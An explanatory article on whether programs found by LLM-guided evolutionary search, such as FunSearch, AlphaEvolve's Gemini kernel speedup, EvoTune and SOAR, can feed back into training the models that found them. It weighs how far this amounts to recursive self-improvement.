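# Can programs evolved by an AI model improve the training of that model?

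## What it means for a search result to feed back into training

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which each improved AI system helps to produce the next improvement. The idea was speculative for most of its history, but a concrete, narrow version has existed since 2023. Researchers have a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) write computer programs. They test the programs automatically and repeatedly ask the model to improve the best ones. This search has produced some programs for training language models, such as code that makes training run faster or a new formula for what a model should learn. A search result feeds back into training if developers use it to train the model that found it or that model's successor.

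### Origins of the idea

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the statistician I. J. Good (1959) wrote that people could set a good enough machine to designing an even better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. The better-known version of the argument, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

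The conclusion follows fairly directly from the definition, but the argument doesn't specify how large each improvement is or how long it takes. It also assumes a machine that already outperforms people at everything. A system that can improve only one piece of its own training code is far less capable than that, but it could still, in principle, contribute to a feedback loop.

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) formalized the idea by describing a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for rewrites. Before making a rewrite, the program must prove, from axioms about the hardware, the environment and itself, that making it now leads to higher utility (a formal measure of future success) than leaving the code alone. Leaving the code alone includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so a rewrite that passes this test is the best one available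 given those axioms and the machine's resources. The machine has to ignore every improvement it cannot prove, which may be most of them when time and memory are limited.

Useful changes to large neural networks rarely come with a proof of that sort. Present-day systems try a change and keep it if a test score goes up, which is far more practical and guarantees much less. (The Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code, takes its name from this swap of proof for testing.)

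### Training a model, then using it

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out roughly random. During training, a program feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. The program measures how far off the prediction was, adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. Developers usually follow this with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, and with reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model produces outputs, some procedure scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring outputs more likely.

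After training stops, people use the model, and answering their questions doesn't change its weights. The model can still use anything in its prompt, such as a program and its score, so it can seem to learn over a long session. That apparent learning disappears once the text is no longer in the prompt. A model that runs a search while its weights stay fixed is called a frozen model.

### How the search works

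The first widely known program search guided by a large language model was Google DeepMind's FunSearch. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, paired a frozen model with an automatic test, the evaluator, and ran them in a cycle:

1. A person supplies the evaluator and a starting program, which can be trivial.
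2. The system draws earlier programs from a database, favouring high scorers, and pastes them into a prompt. FunSearch used two, in order of score, followed by the empty header of a new function.
3. The model writes the new function. (Later systems often ask for an edit to an existing program instead.)
4. The evaluator runs the result and scores it. The system discards programs that run too long or produce invalid output.
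5. The rest go into the database with their scores, and the cycle starts again.

A search that always builds on the single best program tends to get stuck on variants of one idea. FunSearch therefore kept several separate populations, called islands. It periodically emptied the worse half of them and restarted each with a copy of a good program from a surviving island. It is unclear how much such mechanisms help. *AgentDiscover* (2026) cites a comparison of 30 fixed search strategies at equal budgets in which none reliably beat a simple baseline.

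FunSearch's main success was on the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points, in a grid with three values per dimension, such that no three lie on a line. Using on the order of a million samples from the model, Romera-Paredes and colleagues found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. The model wrote only a short function that ranked the grid's points, and a fixed program built the set by going through them in that order and adding each point that didn't complete a line.

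Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* that searching among programs is worthwhile, even though one call to a language model takes far more compute than moving a point. Their reason is that elegant objects often have short programs, while the many mediocre objects that trap an ordinary search often do not. They mostly evolved programs that themselves search. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far, so one slow model call can start a search that tests millions of candidates with little compute.

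### Two generations of circle packing

A standard exercise for these systems is to place a given number of circles in a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) sets out the rules. A circle with centre (x, y) and radius r lies inside the square if x and y are both between r and 1 − r. Two circles do not overlap if the distance between their centres is at least the sum of their radii. A few lines of code can check both conditions and add up the radii.

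The run below is invented, but its arithmetic is correct. It uses five circles so that you can check it by hand, whereas published runs usually use 26. The starting program puts five circles of radius 0.1 in a row and scores 0.5.

For the first generation, the prompt contains that program, its score and a request for something better. Real prompts add hints. The one in *Helix* (2026) gives a sum of 2.635 for 26 circles as the figure to beat, suggests that circles of different sizes may use the space better, and asks for a targeted change instead of a rewrite. Suppose the model returns three programs:

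- One circle in each corner and one in the middle, all the same size and as large as will fit. The radius r satisfies √2(½ − r) = 2r, so r ≈ 0.207 and the score is 1.036.
- A middle circle of radius 0.5, with four small ones in the corners. The small ones have radius 0.086 and the score is 0.843.
- The corner-and-middle layout with every radius at 0.25. The middle circle overlaps the others, so the system discards the program.

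For the second generation, the prompt shows the two valid new candidates with their scores. They share a layout, and the one with bigger corner circles scored higher. The model proposes enlarging the corner circles until they touch each other, at radius 0.25, and fitting the middle circle into the gap, where its radius is √2/4 − 1/4 ≈ 0.1036. The total is then 1.1036. This increases the sum because each 0.01 added to the corner radii adds 0.04 across the four corners and takes only about 0.024 from the middle circle's radius. The result matches the best known sum for five circles listed on Packomania, a website that keeps the records for such problems.

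No such formula is available for 26 circles, and the evolved programs look different. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) prints one that makes a starting guess, perturbs circles at random and passes the arrangement to a standard numerical optimizer to refine. This kind of search can be inexpensive. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* reports ten new records, for packings of between 101 and 114 circles, at a cost of $28.

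### Why a better program does not make a better model

In the five-circle run, the score more than doubled although the model did not change. The improved programs were stored in the database and reached the model only through the prompt. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of removing that channel in *AlphaEvolve*. They gave the model the same starting program every time, so that it never saw its earlier successes, and results on both test problems were markedly worse. In FunSearch, too, the model's weights were the same for the millionth sample as for the first, so the model itself would have been no better at a new task after the search than before it.

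Even resubmitting the full prompt that led to a discovery does not reliably reproduce it. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) took 36 points where a search had reached a new best score and reran the exact prompt behind each one ten times. The reruns almost never reproduced the original program, and the median rerun recovered 76% of the original's score. A breakthrough therefore depends partly on a lucky sample, which the database stores but the model does not retain.

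Pelleriti and colleagues also give reason to question how much a search produces that is worth feeding back. Across 121 runs, about 30% of the lines that a typical search added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier. On mathematical problems, they took programs from the middle of a run and tuned only the numerical constants, with 24 trials each. In 13 of 15 cases, this matched or beat the best score of the whole run. The value of such tuning depends heavily on where the result is used. A model would probably learn little about anything else from a well-tuned constant for packing 26 circles, but a well-tuned constant in training code that runs for months could be very valuable.

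### Routes into training

The simplest way to feed search results back into training is to use them as training data. Developers fine-tune a model on the successful programs, or on the whole record of attempts and scores, hoping it will then produce directly what used to take a long search. This is a form of distillation. Novikov and colleagues call it "a natural next step" to distil the performance of their search system, AlphaEvolve, into the next generation of its underlying models.

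The evaluator's score decides which programs enter the database, but developers can also use it as the reward in reinforcement learning, so that the model's weights change while the search is still running. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) does this for several problems, including circle packing. Training a model on the problem it is trying to solve is called test-time training.

A less direct route is to speed up the training code. The search looks for a better kernel, a small and heavily used program that performs a basic computation on an AI chip, or for better kernel settings. If the kernel computes the same thing in less time, training produces essentially the same model sooner and at lower cost. Any gain in ability depends on how the developers use the savings, such as by training for longer. AlphaEvolve contributed to the training of Gemini, Google's family of language models, in this way.

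The remaining route is to find a better training method, which does change what the model learns. Lange and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve, the same system that packed the circles, to find new loss functions (formulas for the error that training reduces) for mixture-of-experts models. These models send each piece of text to a few of their many sub-networks, and the new loss functions help spread the work among the sub-networks. The search machinery is almost the same for both tasks, but scoring a training method takes much more computation than checking a packing because it requires training a model, if only a small one.

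A change to the scaffold, the code, tools and prompts that turn a model into an agent, follows none of these routes. ShinkaEvolve also designed a scaffold, for competition mathematics. A better scaffold can raise scores for as long as it is used, but it leaves the model's weights unchanged, so performance returns to its old level if the old scaffold is restored. The scaffold affects the weights only if someone takes a further step, such as fine-tuning the model on transcripts of the improved agent's work.

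### Loops, turns and four tests

Romera-Paredes and colleagues use the phrase "closing the loop" for returning scored programs to the database. Self-improvement requires a stricter definition, under which a loop closes only when something found with a model's help changes the training of that model or its successor. In a direct loop, training updates the weights of the model that did the search. In a successor loop, the result changes the training of a later model, which then takes over the search. A turn is one full pass from search through training to a changed model that searches again. Novikov and colleagues say this feedback takes on the order of months for AlphaEvolve.

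Plenty of impressive results involve no loop of either type. According to Google Cloud, the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of its own models. That is a real gain in training, but it went to Klarna's models, while Gemini models power AlphaEvolve's search. Four questions separate such cases from the ones that bear on self-improvement:

1. Is the model that searches also the one that gets the training? In a successor loop the later model counts, provided it takes over the search. Klarna's case fails here, and so does FunSearch, where nobody trained anything.
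2. Do the changed weights persist? A system can update a model for one problem and then throw the update away, in which case the next problem starts from the original model.
3. Is the changed model better at searching? A higher score on some general benchmark does not settle this. The fair comparison gives the old and new weights the same scaffold and the same number of attempts, preferably on problems that played no part in the training. Faster training code has particular trouble with this question, since a model that was cheaper to train need not be any better at finding programs.
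4. Did anyone carry out a second turn? The changed model has to run a new search, and the results have to change the training again. A single turn can establish that a route works, but it leaves open whether the next gain would be larger, smaller or nothing at all.

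## AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a program search system run by Gemini models, had cut Gemini's training time by 1% by improving a single kernel. This is the best-known case of a program search improving the training of the models that run it, and Google published enough numbers to estimate how much this approach can improve training.

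### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve runs the same basic cycle as FunSearch on a much larger scale. FunSearch evolved one Python function of up to about 20 lines, and its evaluator had to finish within 20 minutes on one ordinary processor. AlphaEvolve can edit whole files, hundreds of lines long, in any programming language, changing only the blocks of code that the user marks. Testing one candidate can take on the order of 100 hours of computation, spread over many machines. This is practical because AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples from the model, while FunSearch needed millions.

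Two models write the candidates. Gemini 2.0 Flash is fast, so it produces many ideas, while the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally contributes a better one. Besides earlier programs and their scores, the prompt can contain background from the user, such as equations or a research paper. The models usually answer with edits, each giving a passage to find and its replacement. The evaluators test new candidates on small, easy cases first, then test only the promising ones on harder cases. The database combines islands, as in FunSearch, with a method called MAP-Elites, which keeps the best program of each of several kinds to keep the search varied.

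AlphaEvolve benefits from larger models, whereas FunSearch did not. When Novikov and colleagues reran a matrix multiplication problem with only a small model, the results were clearly worse. This is evidence that a better Gemini should make AlphaEvolve search better, which is one part of a possible feedback loop. The other part is that AlphaEvolve's discoveries improve Gemini, and the main evidence for this is the kernel result.

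### Cutting a matrix into tiles

Most of the computation in training a language model consists of multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. Each entry of the product C = AB combines a row of A with a column of B:

C_ij = Σ_k A_ik B_kj

The matrices are far too big for the small, fast memory next to the chip's arithmetic units, so the kernel cuts them into rectangular blocks called tiles. It loads one tile of A and one of B, multiplies them, adds the result to a running total for the matching tile of C, and moves on to the next pair.

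Tile size has a large effect on speed. If the matrices are n × n and the tiles are t × t, C has (n/t)² tiles. Each needs n/t tiles from A and n/t from B, and a tile holds t² numbers, so the kernel reads 2n³/t numbers from slow memory. Doubling t halves that traffic. However, the tiles have to fit into fast memory together, and large tiles often don't divide the matrix evenly. If a matrix has 384 rows and the tiles have 256, the kernel needs two tiles to cover the rows, and a quarter of the rows it processes are padding. The best tile size also depends on which shapes the chip handles most efficiently, what else needs memory at that moment, and quirks of the compiler (the program that translates code into instructions for the chip).

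Engineers could choose tile sizes with an automatic tuner, which tries many sizes on one matrix shape and keeps the fastest. But this interrupted the researchers' work, and they had to rerun the tuner whenever a shape changed. Alternatively, an expert could write a heuristic, a rule that takes any shape and returns tile sizes. A good heuristic works immediately on new shapes but takes a long time to write. AlphaEvolve's task was to evolve a better heuristic.

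This heuristic was unusually safe to evolve. However the kernel cuts up the matrices, it multiplies the same pairs of numbers and adds up the same products. A bad heuristic can slow the kernel or stop it from running, but it can't make the answer wrong, although adding the products in a different order can change the rounding in the last digits. The evaluator could therefore focus on running time, because no candidate could be fast by skipping part of the work.

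The same white paper reports that AlphaEvolve also found a new mathematical procedure for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers, which uses 48 multiplications instead of 49. The Gemini speedup did not come from this procedure.

### The measured gain

Novikov and colleagues automatically collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users. AlphaEvolve optimized its heuristics on half of these shapes, timing each candidate on real TPUs, Google's AI chips. The researchers used the other half to test whether the winning heuristic worked on new shapes. A heuristic that worked only on familiar shapes might be little more than a list of good tile sizes, which an automatic tuner can already provide.

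The new heuristic sped up the kernel by an average of 23% compared with the one Google's experts had designed, and Gemini's overall training time fell by 1%. Google has deployed the heuristic in production.

The 23% gain is more impressive than it may look next to some other figures in this field, because it was measured against code that specialists had already worked on. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2025), for instance, reports speedups of up to 17 times, but that is a best case, measured against baselines in the general-purpose library PyTorch. The kernels also sped up Meta's recommendation models, which do jobs such as ranking advertisements, and not the language model that wrote them.

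AlphaEvolve also saved engineering time. According to the white paper, optimizing the kernel used to take several months of dedicated work and now takes days of automated experiments. Novikov and colleagues wrote in their announcement that it used to take weeks, so the size of the saving is uncertain. The saving may still matter more than the 1% cut in training time, because Google needs good kernels for each new generation of chips, and expensive hardware runs below its potential until those kernels are ready.

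"Days of automated experiments" doesn't include the time people spend setting up the problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that they put in significant effort over many months to work out hidden constraints and find scoring rules that led to valid solutions. According to the 2025 announcement, most of the mathematical experiments were set up within hours. Both could be true if people can start a search quickly but take much longer to learn what they should have asked for. The kernel was probably one of the easier problems to set up, because running faster is about as clear a goal as an evaluator can have.

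### Why 23% became 1%

The two published percentages allow an estimate of how much of Gemini's training time the kernel took up. Call this share f. "A 23% speedup" has two common meanings, and they give slightly different answers:

- If the kernel runs 1.23 times as fast, its running time falls to 1/1.23 of what it was, a drop of 18.7%. Then 0.187 × f = 0.01, so f is about 5.3%.
- If the kernel's running time falls by 23%, then 0.23 × f = 0.01, so f is about 4.3%.

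So the kernel took up around a twentieth of training time. Matrix multiplication as a whole takes far more than that, so this must have been one kernel among many. The estimate is rough, mostly because Google rounded the 1%. A true figure between 0.5% and 1.5% would put the share between about 2% and 8%. The calculation also assumes that the chip does no other useful work while the kernel runs. If it does, part of the kernel's speedup saves no time, and the kernel's real share of the chip's activity is larger.

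A gain in one component can never exceed that component's share of the total. This is known as Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. If a component takes a share f of the time and becomes s times as fast, the whole job takes (1 − f) + f/s of its former time. Making s enormous removes the second term, but 1 − f remains. For this kernel, the numbers are:

| Speed of the kernel | Training time saved if its share was 5.3% | Training time saved if its share was 4.3% |
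|---|---|---|
| As reported | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Twice as fast | 2.7% | 2.2% |
| Ten times as fast | 4.8% | 3.9% |
| Takes no time at all | 5.3% | 4.3% |

Even a kernel that took no time to run would have cut training time by only about 5%. Repeating the same speedup also saves less each time, because the kernel takes up a smaller share of the run after each improvement. Making it 1.23 times as fast again would save about 0.8% of the slightly shorter run.

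The obvious next step is to improve other kernels, which an inexpensive automated search makes much more practical. If AlphaEvolve could find ten improvements of this size in separate parts of the training code, training time would fall by about 10%. These gains are limited too, because no program can make a chip do more arithmetic per second than its circuits allow. Suppose a training run already reaches half of its chips' peak rate. Perfect code would then double the speed, and further progress would have to come from better chips or from training methods that need less arithmetic. There would be more room for improvement if the code were very wasteful, but it probably isn't, because large companies have strong reasons to fix wasteful code.

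A 1% saving is still worth having. A 100-day training run would end a day sooner, and if it cost $100 million, the company would save about $1 million. But using the extra day for more training would make little noticeable difference to what the model can do.

### Whether this closes the loop

Novikov and colleagues describe the deployment as Gemini optimizing its own training process. But the Gemini 2.0 models that ran AlphaEvolve had already been trained, so the heuristic could not help train them. The savings go to later Gemini models, which makes this a candidate for a successor loop. The loop completes a full turn once a Gemini model trained with the new heuristic runs AlphaEvolve's search. This has very probably happened, since Google keeps releasing new Gemini models and AlphaEvolve still runs on Gemini, but Google has not named the versions involved.

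Even so, a newer Gemini model taking over the search from Gemini 2.0 would be weak evidence of self-improvement. The newer model may well be better at searching, but because of everything else that changed between the versions. Google could have trained the same model with the old tiling heuristic by running the training for 1% longer. The improvement does persist, because the heuristic stays in the training code, but there is little evidence that the feedback made the model better at searching. Google has also not reported a second round of this feedback.

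Novikov and colleagues make a similar assessment in the white paper, calling the gains "moderate" and putting the feedback loops for improving the next version of AlphaEvolve at months. AlphaEvolve found the heuristic in days, so even a search ten times faster would barely shorten the loops. Most of the delay comes from putting the improvement into a training run, finishing the run, and replacing the old model in the search with the new one.

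Novikov and colleagues expect the gains to grow because, as successes accumulate, engineers will see the value of writing good evaluators for more problems, and each evaluator will let AlphaEvolve search for improvements to another part of the infrastructure. This seems plausible for code whose speed or efficiency a machine can measure. There is less reason to expect it in parts of model development where nobody knows how to score a proposal automatically, since they name the need for an automatic evaluator as AlphaEvolve's main limitation.

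### Data centres, chips and attention

The white paper reports three other improvements to Google's computing infrastructure. They are less directly connected to Gemini's training than the kernel is, though they are sometimes listed with it as evidence of self-improvement.

One concerns Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while it still has processor capacity to spare, or the other way round, and the leftover capacity is then stranded. AlphaEvolve evolved a function that ranks the available machines for each job. Let c be the fraction of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m the fraction of its free memory. The score is:

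−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

The last two terms add up to 2 when c and m are equal and to more when they differ, so the function favours machines where the job would take similar fractions of the free processor capacity and free memory. Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 GB of memory. A machine with 4 cores and 16 GB free scores −3, while a machine with 4 cores and 64 GB free scores −4.875. Other things being equal, Borg chooses the machine with 16 GB, leaving a balanced 2 cores and 8 GB free. The machine with 64 GB would have had 2 cores and 56 GB left, and much of that memory might have gone unused.

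Novikov and colleagues evolved this function in a simulator built on past workloads and tested it on recent workloads that the search had not seen. Measurements after deployment confirmed that the function recovers, on average, 0.7% of the computing resources in Google's fleet. The team preferred it to a system trained by deep reinforcement learning, partly because it performed better and partly because engineers can read and debug a few lines of code. The recovered 0.7% could easily amount to more computing than 1% of Gemini's training. But Google can use that capacity for anything it runs, and it has not reported how much, if any, went into training Gemini.

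The second improvement was to the TPU itself. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from the design of an arithmetic circuit in the chip's matrix multiplication unit. The chip's designers checked the change and included it in an upcoming TPU. Software used later in the design process independently caught the same redundancy, so the finished chip might well have been the same without AlphaEvolve. The white paper gives no figure for the area or power saved.

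Finally, AlphaEvolve sped up FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for attention, the operation a language model uses to relate different parts of a text to each other. AlphaEvolve edited code that a compiler had already optimized and that engineers do not normally edit by hand. It made the kernel 32% faster and the surrounding steps 15% faster. These figures are for one configuration of a model used for inference (running a trained model) on GPUs, the more common type of AI chip, so they do not measure training time. Faster inference could help training indirectly, because AlphaEvolve runs a model thousands of times per search and reinforcement learning requires a model to generate outputs to score, but Google did not report using the faster kernel for either purpose.

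The FlashAttention optimization needed much more checking than the tiling heuristic because AlphaEvolve changed the code that performs the computation, where a mistake could have produced wrong answers. The system compared every edit with the original code on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. This review takes expert time, which limits how quickly a company can use such discoveries.

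### What Google reported in 2026

In an update in May 2026, Novikov and colleagues described AlphaEvolve as a core component of Google's infrastructure and a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, added that it had proposed a circuit design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went directly into the silicon of those chips. It is not clear whether this is a new circuit or the one from 2025. If it is the old one, Dean's description is surprising, because standard design software found the same simplification. Better chips would speed up both training and search, but designing a chip often takes years, so a feedback loop through hardware would be slower than one through a kernel.

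According to the update, AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for deciding which data to keep in a cache (a small, fast store), a job that had previously taken people months. In Spanner, one of Google's large databases, it cut the extra data written for each request by 20%. It also suggested compiler strategies that reduced the storage space taken up by software by nearly 9%. Outside Google, the company Schrödinger used it to make its molecular simulation models about four times as fast to train and run. Like Klarna's, these models take no part in AlphaEvolve's search.

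In the update, Novikov and colleagues list neural network building blocks and synthetic data generation among the areas in which AlphaEvolve is driving progress. Both could change what a model learns, and they could matter more for self-improvement than any of the items above. However, the update gives no results for either and does not connect them to Gemini.

The update also contains no new figure for Gemini's training time. Google Cloud repeated the 23% and 1% figures when it offered AlphaEvolve to customers in a private preview, and the product became generally available in 2026. Press coverage still relied on the same result late that year. Playtech.ro's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI* (2026), an article about an interview with DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick, cites it as an example of AI helping to build AI. Google may have made further improvements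 without disclosing them, since training efficiency is a commercial advantage, but the publicly reported gain to Gemini's training from AlphaEvolve is still the 1% from 2025.

### Distillation, the step not yet reported

The white paper proposes, as a next step, distilling AlphaEvolve's search performance into the next Gemini, which could change the model's abilities directly. AlphaEvolve gets much better results from Gemini than people get by asking Gemini the same question many times. If the new model gained some of that advantage, AlphaEvolve could use it to search further. Novikov and colleagues thought distillation would probably improve the next version of AlphaEvolve too.

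The AlphaEvolve paper did not test whether a model improves when it is trained on the programs it evolved. A gain is far from guaranteed, because the model could learn to reproduce particular winning programs without getting any better at finding new ones. The paper mentions one academic project that fine-tunes the model while the search is running, but says its benefits at AlphaEvolve's scale need more investigation.

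As of early December 2026, Google has not publicly reported distilling AlphaEvolve's results into a Gemini model. The closest statement comes from Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of Google DeepMind in August 2026. GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini entwickelt sich jetzt selbst* (2026) reports him as saying that, in an important part of training, the model now generates its own data and explores possible solutions to discover strategies missing from human data. This could describe distilling the results of evolutionary search, but it also fits ordinary reinforcement learning, and the article does not mention AlphaEvolve.

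Kavukcuoglu has made a stronger claim about self-improvement in general, telling the *Financial Times* that it was driving the recent leap in Gemini's capabilities (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). But he did not explain how Google applies it, according to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*, and he also credited investments and research bets that DeepMind had made six or seven months earlier. His remarks make it likely that AI systems contributed substantially to Gemini 4, but we can't tell from them whether any of that contribution came from training on the results of an evolutionary search.

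## EvoTune, SOAR and Evolution Fine-Tuning: training on the results of search

Google has not reported training Gemini on AlphaEvolve's discoveries, but several academic groups have tried this with much smaller models. They run a search, turn its attempts into training examples, fine-tune a model on them, and test whether the model now searches better.

Whether training on the results of search amounts to self-improvement depends largely on which model made the attempts. When a model trains on its own attempts, the new information comes from the evaluator's scores, which the model could not have predicted, and training makes it more likely to write the kinds of programs that scored well. When a small model trains on the attempts of a much larger one, it mostly learns abilities that the larger model already had, which is ordinary distillation from a teacher to a student. This is useful because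 small models are cheap to run, but it doesn't produce a better teacher, so there is no obvious way to repeat it for further gains. Novikov and colleagues' proposal to distil AlphaEvolve into the next Gemini is closer to self-improvement, because both teacher and student would be Gemini models.

### EvoTune: pausing a search to train

Surina, Mansouri and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm Discovery with LLMs*, added training to a search modelled on FunSearch. Their system, EvoTune, first searches with frozen weights. The model receives 400 prompts and writes eight outputs for each, or 3,200 in all. EvoTune then fine-tunes the model on the results, and the updated model continues the search from the same database. A full run uses 2,800 prompts and about 22,400 outputs, so the weights change six times before the last stretch of searching. (ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover, by contrast, update the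 weights at every step of the search.)

EvoTune trains the model on comparisons between outputs that answered the same prompt. It splits the outputs with working programs into a better and a worse half, then pairs them at random across the halves. It also pairs failed programs with working ones. Any pair whose better program scores below the 30th percentile of recent outputs is dropped.

The training method is a form of direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better output of each pair more likely relative to the worse one. Let u₊ be the better output's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the original weights, and let u₋ be the same ratio for the worse output. EvoTune minimizes

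−log σ(β(1/u₋ − 1/u₊)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The constant β, set to 0.4, controls how closely the model must stay to the original. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the inner bracket is zero. The loss falls as u₊ rises or u₋ falls.

Standard DPO has log u₊ − log u₋ inside the bracket. EvoTune's change affects how much variety survives training. Suppose training has to raise σ to 0.88, which requires the bracket to equal 5, and the better output's probability stays the same. Standard DPO has to cut the worse output to 1/148 of its original probability, while EvoTune's version only has to cut it to 1/6. A model trained with EvoTune's version therefore keeps writing a wider range of programs, which a search depends on. When Surina and colleagues compared the two on one task, both beat search alone, but EvoTune's version found better programs and a larger number of distinct scores.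 They also found that training the model to imitate high-scoring programs helped, but less than training it on comparisons.

Every training phase starts from the original weights and uses the database built up so far, so improvements carry over between phases only through the data.

### What EvoTune gained, and at what cost

The experiments covered three optimization tasks. In each, the evolved program is a scoring rule inside a fixed procedure:

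- In bin packing, items arrive one at a time, and the program decides which bin each should go into. The aim is to use few bins.
- In the travelling salesman problem, the aim is a short route through all the cities. The program rates how undesirable each connection is, and a standard local search uses the ratings to get out of dead ends.
- In flatpack, the program chooses where to place small blocks on a grid so as to cover as much of it as possible.

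Surina and colleagues used three small open models, with 1 to 3.8 billion parameters (weights), and averaged ten runs of each. The figures below give the percentage gap between the 50 best programs of a run at the full budget and an ideal or reference solution, so lower is better. The first figure is for search alone and the second is for EvoTune.

| Model | Bin packing | Travelling salesman | Flatpack |
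|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 4.35 → 3.73 | 2.565 → 2.554 | 14.8 → 12.6 |
| Granite 3.1, 2B | 3.33 → 3.18 | 2.534 → 2.504 | 11.1 → 10.5 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini, 3.8B | 3.60 → 3.12 | 2.583 → 2.551 | 12.5 → 11.5 |

EvoTune does better in every comparison, but by very different amounts. With Llama, it closes about 14% of the remaining gap in bin packing but less than half a percent in the travelling salesman problem, perhaps because the fixed local search does most of the optimization there. The advantage holds on new instances of the same tasks. With Llama, for example, the bin packing gap falls from 3.77 to 3.21. The programs therefore generalize to new instances, but these results don't test whether the model has become better at any other problem.

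The results for the single best program, which is usually what a user wants, are noisier. With Granite, the best flatpack program was equally good on new instances whether or not the model had been trained. Surina and colleagues report that nearly every training run raised the programs' average score, but improving the top programs took more careful tuning. Raising the average is easier because the model can do it just by making fewer mistakes.

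EvoTune and search alone were given the same number of outputs, but EvoTune also used computation for training, as Surina and colleagues acknowledge. On bin packing, EvoTune with 16,000 outputs did at least as well as search alone with 22,400 for all three models, so training saved roughly 6,400 outputs. By then EvoTune had completed four training phases, which drew on 3,200, 6,400, 9,600 and 12,800 outputs. Each phase went through its data twice, so the training data came to 64,000 outputs before filtering, counting repeats. Training on a piece of text takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating it, so the training took far more arithmetic than it saved, unless the filter discarded almost all the outputs.

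This estimate is crude. Chips process training text much more efficiently than they generate new text, and running the candidate programs also takes time, so EvoTune would compare better if measured in hours or dollars. But the experiment doesn't show that a lab with a fixed amount of computing should use it for EvoTune instead of a longer search.

### SOAR and the grid puzzles

*Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) provides better evidence on this point. Its method, SOAR, trains one model across hundreds of problems at once. The problems come from ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. There are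 400 puzzles for development and 400 for testing. They are relatively easy for people, but the open models in this study solved only 1% to 2.5% of the test puzzles in one attempt.

SOAR asks the model for a Python program that carries out the rule. For each puzzle, it first samples 3,000 programs and runs them on the example pairs. It then makes another 3,000 attempts at refinement, each time giving the model a faulty program and the wrong grids it produced and asking for a repair. When choosing which program to repair next, SOAR favours those that get more of the examples right but sometimes picks others. Finally, it ranks the programs' output grids by a vote that gives more weight to programs that did well on the examples, and submits the top two, as the benchmark's rules allow.

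Successful programs and repairs are obvious training data, but the search finds no correct program for most puzzles, and the model most needs to improve on those puzzles.

### How a wrong program becomes a correct answer

Pourcel and colleagues get around this with hindsight relabelling, a technique from earlier work in reinforcement learning. A program that fails its puzzle is still a correct solution to a different puzzle, one whose answers are the program's outputs.

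Here is an example using a puzzle from their prompt, in which the rule is to rotate the grid by 180 degrees. Each number stands for a colour. The wrong program is invented, and it only turns the grid upside down:

```
Input       Correct output    Wrong program's output
3 3 8       0 0 5             5 0 0
3 7 0       0 7 3             3 7 0
5 0 0       8 3 3             3 3 8
```

The program reverses the order of the rows but forgets to reverse each row as well. As an answer to the original puzzle it is worthless. SOAR therefore keeps the inputs, replaces the correct outputs with the program's own, and does the same for the puzzle's other grids. The result is a new puzzle, "turn the grid upside down", with a solution that is correct by construction:

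(inputs x, required outputs y), program f → (inputs x, outputs f(x)), program f

Fine-tuning then trains the model to write f when it sees the new puzzle, so it practises inferring a rule from examples even though the original puzzle remains unsolved.

Relabelling can produce many useless examples. A program that returns a blank grid for every input becomes a correct answer to a puzzle from which the model learns almost nothing. Relabelling 6,000 attempts on each of 400 puzzles would produce 2.4 million examples, so Pourcel and colleagues keep at most 50 per puzzle for sampling, half from the most accurate programs and half from the least accurate. They use up to 50 more for refinement, all genuine successes in which a repair turned a wrong program into a correct one.

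With 3,000 samples per puzzle, an untrained 14-billion-parameter model solved 29.3% of the development puzzles. Training only on correct programs raised this to 34.7%, and training on the half-best, half-worst mix of relabelled programs raised it to 36.5%. With relabelled programs chosen at random, the score was only 32.4%. Relabelling therefore improved on correct programs alone by 1.8 percentage points, and only when the relabelled programs were carefully selected. The training data came from the same puzzles used to measure these scores, so the model may have memorized some solutions.

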